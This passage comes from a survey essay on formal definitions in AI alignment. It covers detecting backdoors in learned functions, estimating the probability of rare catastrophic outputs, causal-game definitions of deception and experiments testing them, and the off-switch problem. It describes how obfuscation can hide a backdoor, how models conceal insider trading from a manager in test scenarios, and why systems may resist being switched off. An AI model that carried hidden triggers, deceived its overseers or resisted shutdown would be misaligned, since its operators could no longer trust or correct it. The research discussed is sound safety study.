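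The samples must be small. With 5,000 draws, the defender would almost certainly see the input 642 with its label 1 and learn the backdoor. But with too few draws, it could not learn a more complicated function well enough to predict its values. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size at about 1/(5ε), which is 100 here. Each sample then has at least a four-in-five chance of avoiding every input on which f and f* differ, so the samples that avoid these inputs form the majority in the vote.

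In this tiny class, the defender could skip the voting and reject whenever the function returns 1. The voting method matters because it also works for other classes, and how well it works depends on how flexible the class is.

### What an unlimited defender can achieve

The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of 1,000 functions has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give any single number either label, but none of them labels two numbers 1.

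Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and is reduced to guessing once ε is a large enough multiple of 1/d.

The defender's side of the proof uses a known prediction method that mislabels a new input at most d/m of the time after seeing m − 1 examples. With m at about 1/(5ε), the voting defender loses at most about 15·d·ε of its games. In the worked example, this guarantees a win rate of 97 per cent, a little less than the true 99.9. The attacker's side uses d equally likely inputs that the class shatters, and the attacker changes the answer only on the trigger. f and f* then differ on 1/d of inputs, and f* looks no more unusual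 than f because every possible labelling of those inputs belongs to the class.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because the less often f* may differ from f, the more contrived f* has to be, and a function relearned from a few examples will not reproduce the contrivance. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would then need an ε far below one in a billion. The post argues that this is a reasonable condition for deceptive alignment, because bad behaviour that appeared more often would come up during training, and training would remove it.

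### What a defender with limited time can achieve

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues define a stricter property, efficient defendability. A class is efficiently defendable if some method wins with probability 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a fast algorithm can use labelled examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right.

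Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the slow prediction method with the fast learner and vote as before. The reverse is false, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues build a class of 2ⁿ functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No fast algorithm can learn these functions, but the class is efficiently defendable because the attacker can't find a permitted f*. They also describe a version in which permitted attacks exist and the defender detects them by reading the function's description. They conjecture that ordinary cryptographic tools could replace the random oracle.

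Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only needs to count the checks the tree makes on the given input and reject the input if there are too many.

This works because a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches depth 30 or more. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and one at depth k* in f*. Every input that reaches the same two leaves also gets different answers from the two trees, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. That share cannot exceed ε. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trigger reaches a depth of at most 30 in the original tree, as it almost certainly does,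 it must reach a depth of at least 30 in the tampered one.

The defender here learns nothing about the function as a whole and takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function reaches its answer. They would like similar defences for richer classes, but checking each step of a logical formula for rare combinations of values can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which each step receives every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs.

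If two cryptographic assumptions hold, there is provably no efficient defence against hidden triggers for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express any efficient computation. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

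The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking bits. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a version of the key that works on every input except the trigger, stores the flipped output for the trigger separately, and obfuscates the new program. Without the flip, the two programs would behave identically, so obfuscation would hide the change. The defender can't detect the flip either, because the altered key gives no usable information about the original output. A polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

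A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the two functions differ on one input out of 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of these circuits is far smaller than 2ⁿ. This is a reduction in the full cryptographic sense, which few definitions of AI properties have. But the attacker benefits from the problem being hard, as was also the case when researchers tried to measure robustness.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

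A defender who cannot rule out a bad output may still be able to say how likely it is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take a model M, a formally specified distribution D of inputs, and a test C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

even when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling. The definition needs no attacker and no assumption about how anyone chose the trigger.

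Wu and Hilton experimented on language models with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find how often each token ranked first, then selected tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no input that made the chosen token rank first.

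Two of their methods use importance sampling, which means they draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more common and then correct for the alteration. If an input is 1,000 times more common under the altered distribution, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, works even if none of the sampled inputs produces the target. It records the model's final internal values on n inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real records into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

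Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like the second, which use the model's internal values, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the bad output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Developers could also train a model to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this is ordinary adversarial training on the failures found, but training with an estimate based on internal values could also reduce failures that no search has found.

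Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose a score that allows zeros and a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages, like treating a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive one-in-ten events.

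When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their estimator beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes would usually prefer overestimates to underestimates, so the older method may be the better choice for them even where it is less accurate.

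### Estimating without sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center made beating random sampling its main goal. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates why this might be possible. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and an analyst who understands the model knows that they are independent. If each holds for one in a million inputs, the analyst can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

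The post generalises this into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For any network architecture, there should be an estimator that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, does at least as well as sampling in the same time, on average over a range of questions. An explanation as long as the network still counts as short, and it may be just as incomprehensible to people. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones. The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is only partly formal.

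Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their method describes the distribution of values in each layer by averages, variances and higher-order statistics, which it calculates from those of the previous layer. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, ignoring constants. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions (the operations applied between layers), but the experiments used a standard one. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases more than 100 times better than sampling, and its advantage was larger when estimating the probability of rarer events.

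A network with random weights has no learned behaviour to hide. For a trained network, the estimator would also need an account of the structure that training built. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher giving his own views explains that the centre hopes to record this structure as it forms, because a finished network might be too obfuscated to analyse. He adds that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's returning executive director calls the wider agenda "an ambitious bet".

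### Whether the definitions fit a model that learned to misbehave

In the analogy with deceptive alignment, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is one that cooperates only when it seems to be in training, and D is the training distribution. The trigger depends on what the model treats as evidence that training is over, such as a date or access to real money, so it isn't drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this as the flaw in their analogy.

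The flaw matters most for the voting defence, which works because a function relearned from a few examples is unlikely to contain a contrived exception at a random point. If ordinary training produced the bad behaviour, training more models in a similar way may produce it again, and those models would then outvote the correct answer. Alignment Research Center therefore expects the strategy to transfer poorly. A random trigger is also a poor model of a dishonest supplier, who can usually choose the trigger.

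This objection is weaker against the negative result for circuits, because an attacker who can choose the trigger is at least as strong as one who can't. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as exact as the construction in the proof, but trained networks are already hard to interpret. Unlike the defender in the game, though, developers can watch all of training. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests games in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, or in which f must be learned from a dataset.

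Probability estimates do not rely on a random trigger, but they need an input distribution D that includes the inputs people fear. Wu and Hilton suggest making D wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might meet in use. If D draws each token uniformly from the 48,262 in their models' vocabulary, a trigger that is one exact string of 20 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Their experiments stopped at 10⁻⁹. A trigger that many different inputs can activate would be far easier to find, and a model that looks for general signs of deployment may well have such a trigger.

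The estimate also depends on C, the test for catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center imagines building it from a group of language models that investigate each output, but concedes that a smarter model could fool them. Villa and colleagues faced the same problem with their predicate for acceptable answers.

Neither definition is close to being used on large models. The language models in the two estimation studies have at most four layers, and their catastrophes are single tokens that a developer could block. The defendability theorems concern functions with yes-or-no answers, and the proof for the efficient version of the voting defence requires more than 900 separately trained models at 99 per cent confidence.

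## Deception defined in causal games

A model that behaves well only during training is misleading its developers. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They began with a philosophical account in which a deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. They defined belief and intention by what an agent would do if its circumstances were different, so an observer can test for deception without looking inside the agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restated the definition and tried it on two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*.

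The adversary here is the AI system. It has payoffs and deceives only when doing so increases them, so this is a game in the game-theoretic sense.

### Structural causal games

A structural causal game is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another shows that the first affects the second. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed the framework by adding cause and effect to an existing way of drawing games as graphs. The graph has three kinds of variable:

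- Chance variables, such as whether an army is strong, have known probabilities, which may depend on other variables.
- Decision variables have no probabilities until an agent chooses a policy, a rule for acting on what it observes. The arrows into a decision show what the agent observes.
- Utility variables are the agents' payoffs.

A setting is one outcome of all the random draws. The setting and the agents' policies together determine the value of every variable. Each agent tries to maximise its expected payoff. Sahbane and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy.

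Because the arrows represent causes, an analyst can ask what would happen if someone set a variable to a certain value, or what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Hammond and colleagues point out that game theorists usually leave such questions implicit, but the definitions of belief and intention depend on them.

### Belief, intention and deception

An agent believes a statement φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. The belief is false if φ is false.

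An agent intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting as it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues test this in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) by supposing that a different action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If that would make the other action just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even if he foresaw it.

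The test also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and run the machine, and if someone tries to switch it off before it finishes, it intends to prevent that too.

The simple test can fail when someone acts for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Guaranteeing her the tax saving alone would not change her mind, so the test would wrongly conclude that she did not intend it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would together make the alternative just as good, and require that no smaller set would do. All three benefits belong to this set, but the newsletter that the charity also sends her does not. Their definition also excludes results that come about by luck. If a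 spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield, but a signal fails to arrive and a submarine goes there by chance, the spy did not intend that result.

With these two definitions, an agent S deceives an agent T about φ if three things are true:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own type and either defends or retreats. The target sees this action but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

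| Signaller's type and action | Payoff if the target does not attack | Payoff if the target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A strong signaller gets a payoff of 3, the highest it can get. A weak one gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. Since both types defend, a target that sees a defence still believes the signaller is strong with probability 0.9. It therefore holds back, which is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for attacking.

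Suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The target would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, and held back if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It holds back, so by the definition it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

To test for intention, we compare the signaller's policy with an honest one, under which it defends when strong and retreats when weak. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would choose the honest policy. It therefore bluffs to prevent the attack, so it intentionally causes the target's decision.

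The third clause requires that the signaller not believe it is strong. It would believe this only if it would act differently on observing that it was weak. It defends in either case, so the clause is satisfied. But on this behavioural test the signaller has no belief about its type at all, even though it has seen that it is weak, because its type makes no difference to what it does. Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is weak. That is also true on the test, but the clause concerns the belief that it is strong.

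*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, sets a higher standard, under which a deceiver must privately have accurate beliefs about the facts while misleading someone else. The third clause cannot establish this, because it treats a signaller that knows it is weak the same as one that never learned its type. In the war game, the intention clause rules out the signaller that never learned its type. Even if that signaller were certain to avoid an attack, it would do better by always defending, which averages 2.9, than by always retreating, which averages 2.1, so it does not defend in order to prevent an attack.

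The target's "belief" is also weaker than the word suggests. The target knows that one signaller in ten is bluffing, and seeing the defence leaves its estimate that the signaller is strong at 0.9. The bluff works because retreating would have revealed the signaller's weakness. Many people would call this concealment rather than deception. The definition covers it because the first clause requires the signaller to cause the target's decision, not its belief.

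The signaller gains little by bluffing, since its average payoff is 2.9 if it always defends and 2.8 if it is honest. If fewer than half of all signallers were strong, the target would do better to attack when it saw a defence, so a weak signaller would gain nothing by bluffing.

### Two ways to train an honest agent

Sahbane and colleagues compared two methods of training an agent not to deceive. One comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which describes how to train an agent that has no incentive to control a delicate part of its environment. During training, the agent is rewarded only for effects that follow permitted paths in the causal graph. The variables on the other paths behave as they naturally would, whatever the agent does.

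In the war game, the trainers remove the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision. The signaller then trains as if its action could not affect whether the target attacks. Its choice affects only whether it receives the payoff of 1 for its preferred action, so it learns to retreat when weak.

However, an agent trained this way does not learn to influence anyone for good purposes either. Sahbane and colleagues demonstrate this with a second game, in which the signaller sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and sends a report to a target, which then bets on the number. The signaller usually does best when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2), so it has a reason to lie. The target should still follow the reports, because they are right 90 per cent of the time and a blind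 guess is right only a third of the time. If the trainers remove the path from the report to the bet, the signaller cannot earn anything, and neither agent learns anything.

The other method, shielding, uses a monitor that replaces unsafe behaviour with safe behaviour. Here, the monitor checks whole policies during training.

1. The trainers start with a policy they know to be honest, which serves as the reference.
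2. The program calculates a policy that would earn more.
3. It goes through every possible setting and checks the three clauses of the definition, comparing the new policy with the reference to test for intention.
4. If it finds no deception, the new policy becomes the reference. Otherwise the old one stays.

Without either method, the signaller learned to deceive. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. Only shielding did so in the reporting game, where it let the signaller influence the target by telling the truth.

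For these games, the check is sound and complete, meaning that it rejects exactly those policies that deceive the target about φ. Few alignment properties have a winning condition that a program can check this completely. But the program needs the whole graph, including every payoff, and it checks only for deception about the statement φ that someone supplied in advance, so a policy that deceived the target only about something else would pass.

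Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and list its limits. Each game has a single time-step, the target's policy never changes, and the best policies can be worked out on paper. The trainers need an honest policy to start from, and it is unknown whether the procedure would find good policies in harder problems. Checking every setting is feasible only in tiny games. The war game has two settings and the reporting game has six, but a game with 30 independent yes-or-no chance events would have about a billion. They suggest checking a random sample of settings instead, but that could miss deception in rare ones.

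### Attributing beliefs to language models

A language model doesn't come with a causal graph or a list of payoffs, so an experimenter has to infer its beliefs and aims from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of their intention test to language models. They prove that this version agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and payoffs if the agent is "robustly optimal" and changes its behaviour only to increase its payoff. But language models often change their answers for other reasons, such as a reworded question.

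The test for belief has a similar problem. To find out whether an agent believes φ, an experimenter has to know how the agent would have acted after observing that φ was true or that φ was false. In a causal game, the experimenter can change that observation and nothing else, but with a language model they have to rewrite the prompt, which may also change the role the model adopts.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, explain why this matters in practice in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To evaluate methods that detect deception from a model's internal values, they needed examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. They concluded that the field doesn't have enough of them.

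One difficulty is that a false answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to change what someone believes. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door, is let out by an owner who thinks it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not trying to influence what the owner thinks. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

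Smith and colleagues want to separate such reflexes from strategic deception, which aims at a false belief, but Ward's three clauses don't separate them. The dog would not whine if the door were going to open anyway, so it intentionally causes the owner's decision. The owner falsely believes that the dog needs the toilet. The dog whines whether or not it needs the toilet and doesn't share the belief, so it meets the definition of a deceiver. A stricter first clause, requiring the deceiver to intend the false belief itself, would exclude the dog, but applying it would require evidence about how the dog understands its owner's mind.

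Role play is another difficulty. MASK, a set of honesty tests that xAI uses in its risk management framework, includes a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House. The agent knows about an incident there, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. MASK would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scenario was real. When they asked the same model what job someone who wrote such a prompt was likely to have, it very often suggested AI safety researcher.

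A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and was very hard to dissuade. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a character from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the instruction really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

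Smith and colleagues explain the general problem in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of the three can often infer the third. Biologists can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what animals want. Nobody has a similarly reliable account of what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a pure conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so when two statements conflict, an observer has no independent behaviour to show which one the model believes.

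Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds for the difficulty of identifying deception in models. Models sometimes write down an intention to deceive while reasoning step by step, and Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence for current models. But researchers who rely on it alone will wrongly label a model honest whenever it deceives without writing down its intention. Looking for statements that the model believes are false, instead of for deception, makes examples easier to find, but researchers still need to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says, but behaviour in realistic tasks has many possible explanations besides deception.

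### What a false answer can show

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes four mistakes in inferring deception from a model's answers. It begins with a machine that tosses two coins. The first coin determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit this. One time in four, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This output looks deceptive, but nothing in the machine selected the concealment for its effect on anyone.

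The four mistakes are:

- **Deferred commitment:** treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice.
- **Selection misattribution:** treating a false answer as the one the model preferred, when random sampling may have picked a less likely answer.
- **Utility misattribution:** treating a preference for a false answer as deception without showing that the model prefers the answer because misleading someone brings an advantage.
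- **Emergence misattribution:** concluding that the model developed the deceptive strategy by itself, when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

Shkolnikov tested each of these on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He measured the probability each model gave to each possible answer, which shows its preference before sampling picks one.

To test deferred commitment, he gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had produced the same text up to this point, so the model was in the same internal state each time and could not have made different secret choices. Yet when he asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the instructions had named a secret choice at the start, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So the models could keep a secret,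 but asking them afterwards did not reveal a choice they had made earlier. The result is convincing because the argument about identical states does not depend on statistics.

The selection experiment used questions about an equipment log, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. When the sampling method allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, often even though the model gave the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov also let an outside random process choose between "yes" and "no", and it picked the false answer about 53 per cent of the time. A coin toss would be wrong about half the time, so this figure only illustrates his point. Researchers should look at a model's probabilities, or at many samples, before they attribute a preference to it.

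The experiment on utility comes closest to Ward's intention clause. It uses a scenario by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which a model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has acted on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, asks whether it had non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov told the model either that Amy knew only what Alpha reported or that she had already seen the tip. Concealment can mislead her only in the first case. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in the first case than in the second, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

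Like Ward's test, this experiment breaks the link between an act and its effect and checks whether the agent still prefers the act. The result is evidence that the models respond to whether they can mislead someone. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when questions were worded positively, and 8 and 1 when they were worded negatively. A follow-up experiment did not establish that the models were responding to how much the report could change Amy's beliefs.

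The models did not behave like agents pursuing a stated payoff either. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would have lost Alpha its gains. The preference for concealment rose by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen when concealment would have lost the gains, compared with 12 and 9 points when it protected them. This comparison was exploratory, and the models had done badly on comprehension questions about the payoff rules. If they misunderstood the rules, the result is little evidence of their aims. It does show that a payoff is much harder to control in a prompt than in a graph.

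Finally, Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip with one that also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models therefore came up with the tactic on their own much less reliably than they followed it when told to, as one would expect of any system that follows instructions. Shkolnikov had preregistered his other experiments but not this one.

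The fourth mistake matters less to a definition of deception than the other three. Sahbane and colleagues chose the signaller's payoffs in the war game, but the signaller still deceives the target. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows someone else to supply the objective. The origin of a strategy matters for the separate question of whether a model has goals of its own. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment has established from deceptive behaviour that a model has such goals.

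He applies the same criticisms to Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), who in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* looked for deception that no prompt had encouraged. They gave 16 models logic puzzles about who could contact whom through a chain of acquaintances. One score measured whether a model was better at confirming complete chains than at spotting broken ones, which they took as a sign of a hidden aim. The other measured how often a model got a hard question wrong but answered an easier question about the same chain correctly, which they took as a sign that it knew better. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone is proof, because a consistent error could produce the first and a guess on the hard question could produce the second. But they treat high values of both together as strong evidence.

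Shkolnikov replies that the later answer shows only what the model favours after an easier question, and that the model gains nothing by misleading anyone about a chain of acquaintances. His objection is persuasive because, for most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder, which would also happen if models lost track of long chains and tended to guess in one direction. Ward's definition would require the experimenters to name an outcome the false answers were meant to cause, and the puzzles don't include one.

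### Definitions by effect

Many researchers avoid these problems by defining deception through its effects. Peter Park and colleagues (2024) define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, and it covers both a poker program that bluffs and a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their mistakes.

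*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, defines deception formally, drawing on the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. To separate deception from ordinary error, the survey adds that the false signal should recur in similar situations, become more likely when it is more useful to the sender, and measurably change what the receiver does.

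The survey correctly presents this definition as a way to avoid attributing intentions to models, but the definition still compares the receiver's belief with the sender's and requires a benefit to the sender. Anyone who applies it to a language model has to decide what the model believes and what counts as a benefit, so much of the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe remains.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, go further and leave out the speaker's beliefs altogether. They measure "belief misalignment", how much further from the truth a listener is after a conversation than before it:

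(‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁)/n

Here φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The lists b_start and b_end hold the probabilities that the listener gives these facts before and after the conversation, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. Suppose a house has no garage, but after two messages from the seller, the buyer's probability that it has one rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is then (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. A lie can raise the score, and so can an omission that leads the listener to a wrong conclusion.

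A language model plays the listener and supplies the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues tested belief misalignment on simulated conversations about a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and the division of a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.584 to 0.738 for four other measures. The measure that scored 0.738 counts any change in the listener's beliefs, including changes towards the truth. With only 60 conversations, the small difference between it and belief misalignment may be due to chance.

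Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26 per cent of turns without being told to, and that instructions to deceive increased deception by as much as 31 per cent. The 26 per cent figure matches the average of a simpler measure, in which a language model judges whether each message is deceptive, but belief misalignment averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also report deception at a rate of 43 per cent in models trained with human feedback, the usual method of making chatbots safer. But in their table of scores, the six models with this or similar training average 0.41 and the two without it average 0.43, so the training seems to have made little difference overall. Its effect depended on the task. The larger Llama model they tested scored 0.20 in the house sale before this training and 0.67 after it, but its score for nutrition advice fell from 0.52 to 0.33.

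Because a computer can calculate the measure, developers can also train models to score lower on it. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a small Llama model for keeping belief misalignment low in the house sale, and it scored 0.11 for misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Its score for completing the task was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though they consider this no significant sacrifice. Because training and testing used the same measure, the result doesn't show that people would find the trained model more honest.

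The two kinds of definition disagree about the war game. A target that understands the equilibrium assigns probability 0.9 to the signaller being strong, both before and after a weak signaller defends. Belief misalignment is therefore zero, but Ward's definition counts the bluff as deception. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener who takes almost every statement as true, and for that listener the score would be positive. Conversely, a speaker who passes on a mistake scores high on belief misalignment but does not deceive under Ward's definition, because the speaker believes what it says.

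Evaluations of deception in language models mostly rely on the models' outputs and their effects. MASK compares a model's statements with facts or with what the model says elsewhere, and Abdulhai and colleagues measure the effect on the listener. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of models playing the social deduction game *Among Us*, cites causal game models as formal work on deception but measures deception by its effect on the game's outcomes. Smith and colleagues cite Ward's paper for their definition of strategic deception but explain why they can't reliably label examples of it. Researchers seem to use the causal definition more to explain what they mean by deception than to detect it.

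Measuring effects is enough for many purposes. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery from a model's behaviour and train it away without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone. This is less likely to work against a model that understands how its developers are testing it and behaves well for that reason. Measuring effects also requires someone who knows whether φ is true, because φ appears in the formula. A seller's claims about a garage are easy to check, but developers may not know the truth when a model reports on work they cannot check.

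## Willingness to be switched off

Operators who can't tell whether an AI system is misleading them can still switch it off if it doesn't stop them. A system with almost any goal has some reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it lets its programmers correct it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, keeps safety measures such as the off switch working, and builds only successors that do the same. Researchers have since tried to define this property mathematically.

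### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to maximise a person's payoff but isn't sure what that person wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, bypassing the off switch, and the payoff is U.
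- It switches itself off, and the payoff is 0.
- It defers, which means that it announces the action and waits. The human then either lets it act, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human lets the robot act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so the expected value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, this is at least E[U], the expected value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

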